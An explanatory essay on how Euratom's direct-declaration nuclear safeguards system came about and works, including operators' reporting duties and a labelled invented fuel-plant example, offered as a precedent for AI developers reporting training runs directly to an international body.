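# Euratom safeguards as a precedent for AI developers reporting directly to an international body

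## Who declares nuclear material, and to whom

A company that carries out a large AI training run, the computation that produces an AI model, could register it directly with an international body, or report it to its own government, which would then register it in the state's name. States faced the same choice over nuclear material in the 1950s, and six of them chose to have companies file directly.

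Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by a treaty of 1957. Its members are now those of the European Union, whose institutions run it, though Euratom remains a separate legal body. Since the treaty took effect in 1958, operators, meaning the people or companies legally responsible for nuclear installations, have had to report their nuclear material. Under this system, known as direct declaration, they report to the European Commission, the executive body that Euratom shares with the Union, and their governments receive a copy. Nearly everywhere else, governments collect the figures from their companies and file them under their own name, which is known as state declaration.

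### Safeguards and the nuclear ledger

Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, above all to make a weapon. They exist because civil and military nuclear work share most of their steps. A document of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe describes the two as "almost inseparable" and safeguards as essentially strict accounting and on-site inspection. The danger grows as material moves through the fuel cycle, because someone who diverts plutonium or highly enriched uranium needs less time and fewer plants to make a bomb than someone who diverts ore.

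The accounting half is called material accountancy. A plant keeps a ledger of what it held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out, and its staff periodically measure what is there. If a fuel factory opens the period with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, its books show 520. If the staff find 519.7, the difference of 0.3 kilograms is "material unaccounted for". Such gaps appear even without theft, because no scale is exact and residue stays in pipes and filters, so it takes skill to tell an ordinary gap from one that needs an explanation. Inspectors compare the ledger with the stock and take their own measurements.

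Accountancy tests whether a declaration is correct, so it cannot be used on an undeclared plant, which has no ledger to test. Much therefore depends on who makes the declaration and what happens if they leave something out.

### The usual pattern: the state declares

Most countries come under safeguards through the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material and to conclude an agreement on them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies safeguards worldwide. *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019) explains that the state declares the quantity and location of its material to the IAEA and provides design information on its facilities, and that IAEA inspectors visit to confirm this information.

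The operator reports to a national authority under national law, rather than directly to the IAEA, and the authority combines the reports from all the country's plants into one national account. The IAEA depends heavily on that account, and the technical capability of the national accounting system is one of six factors it weighs when deciding how to apply safeguards in a country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical plants likewise report to a national authority, and the state files declarations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

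It is practical for states to declare nuclear material, because a government licenses its plants, knows who owns them and can send the police. It is also awkward, because the state compiles the records that the IAEA uses to check whether the state is keeping its promise. The IAEA cannot bypass the state and deal with the company. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, points out in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the IAEA has no powers of authorisation over operators. If the IAEA and a state disagree about what their agreement means, no standing court can settle the dispute. The agreements provide for an arbitration panel instead, but nobody has brought a case to one so far. The IAEA's governing board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but that is a political step.

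### The Euratom pattern: the operator declares

In Euratom countries, the operators of fuel factories, power stations and research centres send their declarations and accounts directly to the European Commission. They must then tell their national authorities what they have sent. Mildenstein stresses that the member state has no right to intervene between the operator and the Commission. Södersten writes that the 2005 Commission regulation, which governed the reports until 2025, was addressed to operators and placed no obligations on governments, while national authorities were to be informed and consulted.

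EU law does not require a member state to have its own safeguards authority. When Södersten compared four countries with nuclear reactors, she found that Germany and Spain had no separate authority for the task, while Sweden and Finland had kept theirs. Germany's safeguards rules therefore came only from the international and European levels. Södersten thinks this variation is unfortunate, because operators in different countries may not face quite the same burden. Four countries are too few to show how large that difference is, and she calls her findings descriptive. They do show that operators can declare material directly without a national safeguards authority, and that some governments still want one.

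Lawyers call this kind of arrangement supranational. A Euratom regulation binds operators directly, whereas states usually have to pass their own laws before a treaty they have signed binds a company. The Commission makes the safeguards regulation, and the Council, where the governments sit, approves it. The first two such regulations date from 1959, and the current one, Regulation 2025/974, entered into force in July 2025. Governments can influence the rules at the approval stage, but they cannot hold up an individual report. The European Parliament has very little say at any stage. Södersten remarks that the 2005 regulation was adopted with "very little political input" and without background papers that the public could easily find.

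The states also handed over powers. Mildenstein, citing a 1978 ruling of the Court of Justice, concludes that safeguards are no longer a matter of national sovereignty. The Commission sends in its own inspectors and has to consult the state only before an inspector's first assignment there. Plants also need the Commission's approval for the techniques they use to chemically process spent fuel. The IAEA has no equivalent power.

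The Court of Justice has jurisdiction over the Commission, member states and companies. If an operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can ask the Court's president for an order to compel it, and the president must decide within three days. If a government breaks the safeguards rules and misses the deadline to correct the breach, the Commission can take it to the Court without the preliminary exchange of letters that EU law normally requires. A company can also ask the Court to annul a Commission sanction.

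Mildenstein, who works for the Commission, describes these regulatory and enforcement powers as unique at the international level. In the same OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, she judges the IAEA's system less effective because it has no court. Her comparison of legal powers gives good grounds for thinking that Euratom can compel an operator where the IAEA cannot. It does not show that Euratom would find a hidden plant sooner, and she notes that its inspectors do not routinely use techniques for finding undeclared activity, such as environmental sampling.

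### Why six governments accepted it

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany gave up this much authority for practical reasons. In the mid-1950s western Europe was short of energy and expected a great deal from nuclear power, and the nuclear material came largely from the United States, which attached conditions.

The *Report by the United States Atomic Energy Commission on European integration* (1956) sets out the conditions for receiving American uranium. In February 1956 President Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactors and bombs, for civil reactors abroad. A country that received some of it could not pass it on to another country and, as a rule, could not have uranium enriched above 20 per cent. It had to send used fuel for reprocessing to plants that the Commission ran or chose, and it had to admit Americans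 to check that nothing was used for military purposes. For the six countries acting together, the Commission suggested an initial allocation of at least 5,000 kilograms and up to half of the total, and thought that some of the basic conditions "could perhaps be modified".

Euratom's founders most wanted to avoid giving American inspectors their own rights inside Europe. Södersten explains that a clause granting such rights would have infringed Euratom's sovereignty, and that a European safeguards system made the clause unnecessary because Euratom itself would answer for the material. On her account, the system served an economic purpose, which was to make the imports possible.

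*The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar, 1999) uses diplomatic correspondence to show that American diplomats also saw an advantage in a single safeguards organisation. In May 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the German minister for atomic energy, Franz-Josef Strauss, that one large and responsible organisation would be easier to deal with than separate controls in many countries. Ten days later the State Department sent its missions in the six capitals a telegram setting out its views on Euratom. Skogmar reads the telegram as making American cooperation conditional on only one point, tight control of fuel. If Euratom did not own the fuel, its authority had to be "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". Meanwhile Jean Monnet, the French champion of European integration, was pressing the Americans to let Euratom inspect itself, which conflicted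 with the principle of every bilateral agreement the United States had.

CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, from a digital archive on European integration, records that the United States and Euratom's six member states signed a memorandum on a joint power programme on 29 May 1958. According to a US State Department record of the time, Euratom had asked for help in building enough American-type reactors to supply a million kilowatts by 1963. Skogmar writes that in the agreement that followed, the United States accepted self-inspection of exported nuclear material for the first and only time. The reactor programme went badly, but the safeguards worked and outlasted it.

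Supply explains the American terms, but it does not fully explain how hard the French fought over them. In 1954 West Germany had promised its allies that it would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. But it had qualified the promise by referring to the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its undertakings, and Skogmar doubts that anyone regarded the promise as fully reliable. Deschamps writes in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* that France wanted above all to prevent an independent German atomic industry and to secure cheap fissile material for its own plants.

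German industry suspected that Euratom was a scheme to bind Germany to French state planning, and German negotiators worried that inspections would be a cover for industrial espionage. Strauss admitted in private that he also wanted to keep a German nuclear weapon possible. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer overruled the doubters because he thought nuclear cooperation was crucial to relations with France, and he warned his ministers that American pressure was mounting. In return, France promised in November 1956 to work towards completing the Euratom and Common Market treaties at the same time. Germany, which cared more about the Common Market, had pressed for this link. The bargain was still unequal, because France would keep its defence sector outside inspection and so could examine all German nuclear activity while Germany could see only part of France's.

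Södersten puts American supply first and the German motive second. Skogmar comes closer to the reverse, describing Euratom, "with some simplification", as a temporary means of keeping Germany non-nuclear until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His main evidence is American, so it is stronger on what Dulles wanted than on what persuaded the Italian or Dutch governments. The two accounts are compatible. The United States had a near-monopoly on supply and could insist on controls, while Germany caused the most concern, so its neighbours had their own reasons to want those controls to be strict.

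### Who owns the material

The Euratom negotiations, unusually, gave a European institution ownership of fuel in reactors that belong to others. The French delegation had declared common ownership non-negotiable, and the Americans had asked for that or its equivalent. Deschamps dates the settlement to a conference of heads of government in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957, which limited common ownership to "special" fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

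The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out the ownership rules in Articles 86 to 91. Article 86 makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. Article 87, a condition of Adenauer's consent, gives whoever has properly come into possession of them an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's obligations, notably on safeguards. The holder also takes any gain or loss in value. A utility that buys enriched fuel therefore decides when to burn it and bears the loss if prices drop, while the Community holds title through a special account.

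The Community's ownership of nuclear material is nominal, though it has had some legal use. Mildenstein notes that the Court, in its 1978 ruling, reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material necessarily concerns the Community, since the material is its property. That supported the Community's power to join international agreements on the subject. The Community owns only material that is under safeguards, and ores and natural uranium stay under the property law of each member state. Skogmar records that several of the clauses on supply and property were no longer applied once uranium became plentiful in the 1960s. The reporting duty remained. It never depended on ownership, because the safeguards chapter covers ores that the Community has never owned.

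### The Commission's two duties

Under Article 2(e) of the treaty, the Community must use "appropriate supervision" to prevent anyone from diverting nuclear materials from their intended use. Article 77 of the consolidated treaty divides this task in two. The second part, Article 77(b), requires the Commission to satisfy itself that operators and states comply with the rules on supply and with any safeguards commitment the Community has made to a foreign state or an international organisation. These commitments include the American bargain, the later agreement with the IAEA, and today's nuclear cooperation agreements with nine countries, among them Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States.

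Under Article 77(a), the Commission must ensure that nobody diverts ores, source materials (chiefly natural uranium and thorium) or special fissile materials from their intended uses "as declared by the users". The Commission therefore checks how operators use material against what they declared. An operator who declares one civil use and switches to another without saying so has broken the rules, but a nuclear-weapon state that openly sets material aside for defence has not, because the treaty does not ban weapons. The system depends on declarations that are complete and arrive early enough to check, so the treaty and the regulations under it specify in detail what operators must declare.

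## What a nuclear operator must report to the European Commission

The European Commission's current safeguards regulation, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), is 131 pages long. The legal text takes up the first 23 pages, and the rest consists of questionnaires and report forms.

An "operator" under the regulation includes anyone planning a plant, so the duty to report starts before there is anything to inspect. It lasts until a check confirms that the nuclear material is gone and the plant can no longer process any.

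This section uses an invented plant that will make fuel for power stations as an example. The plant expects its first uranium on 1 March 2030 and works with uranium enriched to 4 per cent, meaning that 4 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The plant's dates and quantities are made up, but the deadlines and formulas are real.

### The effective kilogram

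Several of the duties depend on how much material a site holds, and a plain weight would be a poor guide, because a tonne of natural uranium is much less use to a bomb-maker than a few kilograms of plutonium. The regulation therefore uses a unit called the effective kilogram. For plutonium it equals the ordinary weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × enrichment × enrichment

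At 4 per cent enrichment, each kilogram of uranium counts as 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 effective kilograms, so 625 kilograms (1 ÷ 0.0016) make up one effective kilogram. The plant's stock of 50,468 kilograms comes to about 81 effective kilograms.

Multiplying the uranium's weight by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235. Multiplying by the enrichment again makes the same amount of uranium-235 count for more when it is more concentrated. The weight of natural uranium is instead multiplied by a fixed factor of 0.0001, which is the value the formula gives at exactly 1 per cent enrichment. The factor for depleted uranium and thorium is half that.

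| Material | Mass that makes one effective kilogram | Uranium-235 in that mass |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | none |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.23 kg | 1.11 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 4% | 625 kg | 25 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg | about 70 kg |
| Depleted uranium | 20,000 kg | 100 kg at most |

The regulation gives no reason for squaring the enrichment, but the effect fits its stated aim that reporting should reflect how suitable a material is for non-peaceful use.

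Reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants must submit the full set of reports regardless of how much nuclear material they have. Any other site must do so only if it has more than one effective kilogram.

### Before the first uranium arrives

The operator first files a preliminary declaration with the Commission and the government, as soon as the main design options are settled. By the time it first applies for a construction licence, it must also tell the Commission who owns the plant, who will run it, where it will be built, what it is for and how much it can produce. It may add drawings of how material will flow through the building.

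Operators file this early so that safeguards can be planned into the facility, an approach specialists call safeguards by design. A camera or weighing station is easier to include in the drawings than to fit into a finished hall. For this requirement, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) drew on the example of Finland and Belgium, whose nuclear regulators had already worked this way.

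The complete technical declaration is due at least 200 days before the first material arrives. For the invented plant that is 13 August 2029. The treaty calls the contents "basic technical characteristics", which undersells them. The questionnaire for fuel factories has forty points, and only the last is optional. Among other things, the operator has to describe:

- the layout of the building and the routes that material takes through it;
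- the planned throughput and the largest stock the plant can hold;
- each stream of scrap and waste;
- how much uranium is likely to stay behind in the equipment, and how staff will measure or calculate it;
- every measuring point, with its method, its accuracy and how often staff recalibrate it;
- how the plant combines its separate measurement errors into one overall limit.

The treaty requires operators to declare technical characteristics only as far as the Commission needs them for safeguards. German industry feared losing this kind of information to competitors when the six governments negotiated the treaty. An operator who thinks a question does not apply has to say why.

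The Commission's inspectors have six months to send their first observations or ask for more information, and the operator then has 30 days to answer. If the operator later changes the plant's purpose, type or layout, it must declare the change as soon as it decides to make it, and at least 20 days before work starts. It must declare most smaller changes no later than 30 days after the work is finished.

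### Rules for one plant

The Commission uses the declaration to write rules for this plant alone, which the regulation calls "particular safeguard provisions". After "close consultation" with the operator and the government, it addresses the rules to the operator as a formal decision and sends the government a copy of the notification.

The decision divides the plant into material balance areas, which are parts of the site where the operator can measure the stock inside and everything that enters or leaves. A small factory might be a single area, while a larger one might have separate areas for its store and its workshops. The decision also specifies where staff must take measurements, how they keep records and how often they take stock. It covers seals and cameras, on terms agreed with the operator, and lists the plant's essential equipment. The list matters again decades later, because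 a plant counts as decommissioned only after somebody has removed or disabled that equipment.

If the rules require special services, the Commission pays the operator's costs, but no profit, under an agreement both must sign before work begins. The regulation includes no general payment for the everyday work of keeping the accounts.

The operator has strict deadlines, but the Commission has none for this decision. Under the regulation's preamble, the Commission should try to decide before the plant starts up. Until it decides, the operator follows the general rules, which include default deadlines to cover this period.

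### A year of monthly reports

Suppose the plant has been running for a while and its staff count the stock on 30 June 2031. The accounting year then runs to the next count, planned for 30 June 2032. By 15 November 2031 the operator must send the Commission an outline of the coming year's activities, with a provisional date for the count. By 21 May 2032, 40 days before the count, it must send a programme for the count. Inspectors use both documents to plan their visits.

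In between, the operator files an inventory change report every month, within 15 days of the month's end. If nothing has moved, it must still file a report carrying forward the previous month's closing stock. A missing report therefore always means a reporting failure rather than a month without movement.

The form is detailed. If a lorry delivers 2,000 kilograms of uranium powder on 9 October, the October report must include an entry of 2,000,000 grams of uranium and 80,000 grams of uranium-235. The entry also gives the supplier's name for the batch, the material's physical form, the container type and the place in the plant where staff recorded it. A code shows whether the weight was measured or estimated, and whether this was done at the plant or elsewhere.

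If a shipper declares 2,000 kilograms and the receiving plant's scales show 1,999.2, the plant's operator reports the missing 0.8 kilograms separately as a shipper/receiver difference. Otherwise the plant's overall stock figures could hide a loss in transit. Operators also cannot overwrite a mistaken entry. They file one line that deletes it, identifying it by its report and line number, and another that gives the correct entry, so both entries stay on record.

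Each entry also has a field for a code showing whether the uranium came with conditions from a foreign supplier. This helps the Commission keep the Community's promises to countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States. Fuel makers mix uranium from many sources, which the regulation allows unless the agreement with the supplier country forbids it. The conditions then apply in proportion, so if a quarter of the uranium in a blend came with Canadian conditions, a quarter of the product, the scrap and the waste has the Canadian code. These shares exist only in the accounts, because the Canadian uranium cannot be told apart from the rest after blending.

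The operator must keep the plant records that support its reports, including weighing slips and calibration data, for as long as the material is on site and at least five years afterwards. It must be able to use them to justify every declaration. The rules also cover carriers, which may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt, and brokers, which must keep their records for five years after a contract ends.

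### The yearly count

Staff must count and measure the whole stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts. Within 30 days of each count, the operator sends the Commission a list of every batch found and a material balance report, which compares the count with the books. For the invented plant, both are due by 30 July 2032.

The balance report below follows the order the regulation sets. The last column, which is not part of the report, shows a made-up measurement error for each line, assuming the plant measures its stock to within 0.02 per cent, its receipts and shipments to within 0.03 per cent and its waste to within 10 per cent.

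| Line | Uranium (kg) | Assumed standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening physical stock | 50,000 | 10.0 |
| Receipts | +20,000 | 6.0 |
| Shipments | −19,500 | 5.9 |
| Measured waste | −20 | 2.0 |
| Closing book stock | 50,480 | 13.2 |
| Closing physical stock | 50,468 | 10.1 |
| Material unaccounted for | −12 | 16.6 |

The regulation defines material unaccounted for as the physical stock minus the book stock, so a shortage appears as a negative number. The plant is short 12 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent enrichment, which contain 0.48 kilograms of uranium-235.

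Whether that is alarming depends on how well the plant measures. Independent errors partly offset one another, so they do not simply add up. Statisticians square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

√(10.0² + 6.0² + 5.9² + 2.0² + 10.1²) ≈ 16.6 kilograms

With errors of that size, a plant from which nothing had been diverted would show a gap of 12 kilograms or more, in either direction, in nearly half of all years. If the plant's measurements were four times as precise, its standard error would be about 4 kilograms. A gap of 12 kilograms would then occur by chance only about once in 250 years, and the operator would have to explain it.

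The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is often not true. If one scale weighs everything and reads slightly high, the error almost cancels out of the balance, because it inflates what came in, what went out and what is left in the same proportion. An error of 0.02 per cent changes the 12-kilogram gap by about 2 grams. But if only the receipts read 0.03 per cent high, the error does not cancel, and the books gain 6 kilograms a year of uranium that never existed. This is why the questionnaire asks about random and systematic errors separately.

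The regulation sets no figure for an acceptable gap. The operator describes its own method for judging the gap in the technical declaration, tests each balance against it and keeps the results for the inspectors. This could give a plant with poor instruments a wide margin. The regulation limits that risk in part by requiring measurements that meet the latest international standards or match them in quality. Inspectors can also see how the plant calculated its margin.

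In the example, even good accounts would hardly show a theft of 20 kilograms a year in any single balance. Over five years, though, the theft would total 100 kilograms, while the standard error of the combined balance would be only about 24 kilograms. The error grows slowly because each year's opening stock has to equal the previous year's closing stock, so the errors in the intermediate counts cancel out. Several years of accounts are therefore much better than one at exposing a slow theft, provided that the inspectors know about any fault that repeats every year.

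After the count, the operator corrects the books by 12 kilograms, recording the correction on a separate line as material unaccounted for. The opening balance for the new year is 50,468 kilograms.

### Reports that cannot wait

The operator records a gap within the normal error in its yearly balance. If an unusual event makes it think that material has been, or might have been, lost or gained, it must send a special report as soon as it becomes aware. It must also send one if a barrier unexpectedly fails badly enough that someone could remove material without permission. A burst tank or a breached store wall would require a report even if no material turned out to be missing. The operator sends what it knows at the time and adds the cause later. It must also send a special report if a consignment appears to be lost or is considerably delayed in transit.

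An operator must notify the Commission before it sends nuclear material outside the Community. This also applies to shipments between France, the Community's only nuclear-weapon state, and any other member state, but not to shipments between two other members. The notice must arrive at least eight working days before the operator packs the material. For imports, the notice must arrive at least five working days before the operator unpacks the material, and no later than the day of receipt.

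These notices are required above one effective kilogram, which is 625 kilograms for the invented plant. An operator cannot avoid the rule by sending small loads. If it ships 60 kilograms a month to a customer in one foreign country, each load is far below the threshold, but the operator must still give notice because the year's total is 720 kilograms.

If a supplier country has kept the right to approve re-export, the operator must give notice of the transfer and then wait until the Commission confirms that the country has agreed.

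### The government's copy

Article 79 of the consolidated Euratom Treaty requires operators to notify their national authorities of any communications they send to the Commission under the declaration and record-keeping rules. The reporting forms repeat this requirement. Neither the treaty nor the regulation requires operators to get their government's approval before sending them.

Governments get more than a copy in a few cases. They receive the preliminary design declaration, and notice of any significant changes to it, at the same time as the Commission. The Commission must consult them on the rules specific to each plant, and a government may ask it to revise those rules. A government can also send officials with the inspectors, as long as the officials do not delay them.

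The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), written as Britain prepared to leave Euratom, said that the Commission's safeguards directorate acted as the "State System of Accountancy and Control" for Britain and the other members in meeting certain international reporting obligations. In most countries, a national authority does this job.

A government that wants to follow safeguards closely has to arrange this itself. France has a committee that represents its authorities in Euratom matters. *Centralized Monitoring Of Inspection Data In France* (Debruyne and Breton, 2021) describes how a French state institute supports that committee by collecting data on Euratom inspections of French plants. Debruyne and Breton value the data because it helps the authorities judge how well safeguards work in their country.

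The Commission's authority extends even to the definition of waste. Under the EU's safety directives, the member state has a direct say in what counts as radioactive waste. Under safeguards rules the Commission is the regulator, so a government cannot remove uranium from the safeguards accounts by classifying it as waste. In its proposal, the Commission explains that the definition has to reflect the risk that someone recovers the material and diverts it.

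### When the government reports instead

Operators report for themselves, with one exception. Many places, such as university laboratories and firms that use depleted uranium as shielding, hold small amounts of nuclear material. A government can ask the Commission to group these holders under a national authority, which supervises them, makes sure that each counts its stock, and files one declaration for all of them. The declaration must still identify what each one has. A group may hold no more than one effective kilogram in total, but a country can set up more than one group.

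Euratom therefore allows states to make declarations in one area, where the amounts are small and this saves a great deal of paperwork. The Commission can still see each holder individually, which it could not do from a combined national total.

Where there is no national group, a small holder can join the "catch all" area and report directly on simplified terms. The limits are 350 kilograms of depleted uranium, 200 kilograms of thorium, 100 kilograms of natural uranium, 1 kilogram of low-enriched uranium, and 5 grams of highly enriched uranium or of plutonium. A holder with several materials adds up the percentage of each limit it has used. A laboratory with 2 grams of plutonium and 300 grams of low-enriched uranium has used 40 per cent of one limit and 30 per cent of another, a total of 70 per cent. If it acquires another 2 grams of plutonium, it reaches 110 per cent and must tell the Commission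 immediately.

A holder below the limits sends a list of its items once a year, by 31 January. It also files a change report once a year, but if an item moves, the report is due within 15 days of the end of that month.

Some operators have lighter reporting duties than a fuel factory. The operator of a site with up to one effective kilogram of nuclear material fills in a much shorter questionnaire, and the Commission can issue one set of rules for many such sites. An operator that uses depleted uranium only for non-nuclear work can apply to report yearly. Mine operators declare a mine 120 days before extraction starts, then report once a year how much ore they have dispatched, and report each export separately. The regulation does not cover products such as alloys and ceramics if their use is non-nuclear and the uranium in them cannot in practice be recovered.

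### Inspectors, secrecy and foreign owners

The treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people dealing with material or plants under safeguards. They need only show a document that proves their authority, but they have this access only as far as they need it to apply safeguards and check compliance. Operators must show them the original operating records. An operator of a full-scale plant must also give them an up-to-date list of what it holds if they make a reasoned request.

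Operators announce their stocktaking dates, so they have a good idea when inspectors are likely to come. Inspectors also have the right to visit between those dates.

The system has grown since the 1960s, when it covered 29 mines and about 140 installations. At some point after the 2005 regulation, the Commission was monitoring around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders, and checking about 9,000 accounting declarations a year. The later count may still include British plants.

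The Commission receives floor plans, production capacities and the location of nuclear material in almost every member state. Article 40 of its regulation applies the Commission's own security rules to this information, including those for classified information, and requires that it be sent in line with national rules. An operator can ask for special arrangements for particularly sensitive records and for notices of shipments. Under the preamble, the Commission should make "every effort" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, which is weaker than an obligation, and Article 40 sets no penalty for a leak. The regulation lets the Commission pass the information to the IAEA.

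Under Article 41, if a person or company based outside the Community controls a plant, the plant's local management must fulfil every duty in the regulation. An American or Japanese parent company therefore cannot argue that the figures are held at a head office beyond the Commission's reach. The rule works well for nuclear material because the people on site can weigh the uranium themselves. It would work less well for information that only the parent company had.

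### What changed in 2025

The Commission has rewritten the reporting rules several times since 1959, most recently in 1976, 2005 and 2025. Its proposal for the 2025 version relied on an evaluation it had completed in 2022, which found that the 2005 regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective, mostly because the industry and its technology had changed. Operators were planning kinds of facilities that the old questionnaires did not cover, such as deep repositories for spent fuel, factories that seal the fuel into canisters, and new types of reactor.

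According to the European Commission's (2025) summary, the new regulation includes questionnaires for these plants and brings the early design declaration into the rules for new builds, major modifications and decommissioning. It reduces the burden on holders of small amounts of nuclear material, requires more electronic reporting, and updates definitions to fit EU safety laws passed since 2005. Operators must still report directly to the Commission.

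The Commission received contributions from 85 operators and 23 national authorities, and it reports that they generally agreed with its views. It did not carry out an impact assessment or a public consultation, citing the sensitivity of safeguards information and the technical nature of the rules. Södersten's complaint that politicians and the public had hardly any part in the 2005 regulation applies to much of this process too.

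The governments did influence the rules. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2024) submitted the text to the member states' ambassadors for political agreement in June 2024. Pacheco (2024), citing three diplomats in Euronews, reported that the discussions mainly concerned the level of inspections and that the new rules would bring more of them. The final regulation does not specify a number of inspections, and according to its preamble, they should be limited to the purposes of the treaty's safeguards chapter. This reads more like a reassurance to governments than a promise of more inspections.

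The regulation's scope also narrowed. Cooperation agreements with foreign suppliers can cover items other than nuclear material, and the Commission has to send those suppliers yearly inventories of these items. A draft that the Council of the EU worked on in 2024 would have brought them under the regulation, but the final version covers only nuclear material. The supplier countries' conditions still apply to the other items, so the Commission has to get its figures for them another way.

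Operators are moving to the new rules in stages. The new technical questionnaires have applied since 16 December 2025. Operators will keep using the 2005 forms for their monthly and yearly accounts until 16 October 2028.

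## How operators' reports reach the IAEA, and who inspects

Operators in the Euratom countries report to the Commission's safeguards staff in Luxembourg, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the member countries without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards by the IAEA in Vienna. When diplomats negotiated that treaty in the 1960s, Euratom's inspectors had been visiting plants for years, and its members did not want to give up those inspections.

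### The dispute over Article III

The first American draft of Article III, the treaty's safeguards article, named the IAEA as the inspector. A training text from PNNL, an American government laboratory, attributes this choice to the membership of the Geneva disarmament conference. Most countries there belonged to the IAEA. Only Italy also belonged to the Common Market, and it had not been very active in Euratom. American officials had asked Euratom's members what an inspection clause should contain, but the members could not agree. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands seemed willing to support a treaty even if it brought some inspection.

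West Germany and others resisted, partly for commercial reasons. According to a 1980 article in the IAEA's bulletin, states without nuclear weapons feared losing ground to the nuclear powers, whose civil industries could benefit from their military work. They also feared that inspectors might steal industrial secrets. German negotiators had had the same fear about Euratom ten years earlier. The states without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspections of their civil plants too. According to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan joined the Community's non-nuclear states in opposing a clause that bound only countries without nuclear weapons.

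Inspectors' nationality also mattered. Södersten explains that the Commission could assign inspectors to their home countries, which the IAEA could not, and that some governments did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants. Euratom's non-nuclear members, with the Commission's support, demanded that the Community's safeguards count as equal to the IAEA's.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, insisted that Article III name only the IAEA, according to the American *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (April 1967). Moscow objected that Euratom would be inspecting itself. Euratom's member governments appointed the Commission, and its inspectors came from the same countries as the plants. If its findings alone had counted, the Soviet Union would have had to rely on West Germany and five of its allies to confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. The United States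 had accepted self-inspection in 1958 for the material it supplied, but Moscow had no reason to trust Euratom in the same way.

The two sides agreed on wording. According to an official history released by the US State Department, Soviet negotiators refused any mention of other safeguards systems or of a verification agreement for Euratom, but they understood that Euratom could make an agreement with the IAEA on its members' behalf. They would reject "multilateral" but would probably accept that parties could conclude agreements "individually or together with other states". On 1 September 1967 the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, offered a compromise.

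Later that month the European Commission (1967) pointed out to the Council of Ministers that the Soviet and American positions were converging. In October the American ambassador, Schaetzel, accepted the Soviet draft because he believed it would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate with the IAEA as a group (*Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*, 1967).

The final treaty uses almost exactly the wording the Americans expected Moscow to accept. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, credits the Community's members, who wanted to preserve their system, with the idea of letting states act as a group. The wording let the Soviet Union avoid recognising Euratom in the treaty, and still allowed Euratom to sign an agreement under it.

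Ratification of the treaty was then the only leverage Euratom's members had left. Most of the non-nuclear members signed it, which let them take part in the talks on inspection standards, but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory deal with the IAEA, according to the American lawyer George Bunn, whom Södersten quotes. On signing, they also put on record that any such deal must not affect the rights and obligations of the states and the Community.

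### The agreement of 1973

The parties signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, and the IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* and others (1973). Seven states signed, together with Euratom and the IAEA. France, which had nuclear weapons, made a separate agreement later. Mildenstein notes that the 1973 agreement was the first safeguards agreement with a group of states under the treaty. It came into force in 1977, more than eight years after the treaty opened for signature. Soviet negotiators had thought a three-year transition too long.

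Most of the agreement follows the model the IAEA uses with single states, but the parties attached a Protocol of 25 articles that adapts the model to Euratom. Article 3 of the agreement contains the compromise. It requires the IAEA to apply its safeguards in a way that lets it verify the findings of the Community's system, partly through independent measurements and observations. The IAEA must also take "due account" of how effective that system is. Each side kept what it had most wanted, which for Euratom was its inspectors and reports, and for the IAEA was the right to take its own measurements and reach its own conclusions.

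Article 3 does not specify how much "due account" would reduce inspection. The parties left that to more detailed rules, and the European Commission (1979) later described its talks with the IAEA on such rules as "lengthy and difficult".

### One report, from the plant to Vienna

The invented fuel plant from the previous section listed a delivery of 2,000 kilograms of uranium powder in its October report to the Commission.

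Under the Protocol, the Commission then collects the reports, keeps central accounts from them, and carries out "technical and accounting control". If the powder came from another plant in the Community, for example, the Commission also has the sender's report and can compare the two weights. It produces its own inventory change report only after this work, and sends it to the IAEA every month within time limits the two bodies have agreed.

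The IAEA therefore receives the Commission's report, not the operator's own. The Commission's report is arranged by material balance area and by batch, with notes explaining the changes. The IAEA adds the 2,000 kilograms to a single inventory of all the material under the agreement, whatever its origin. The Commission needs the codes that mark a share of the uranium as subject to Canadian conditions for its accounts, because it has to answer to Canada, but the IAEA does not need them for its inventory.

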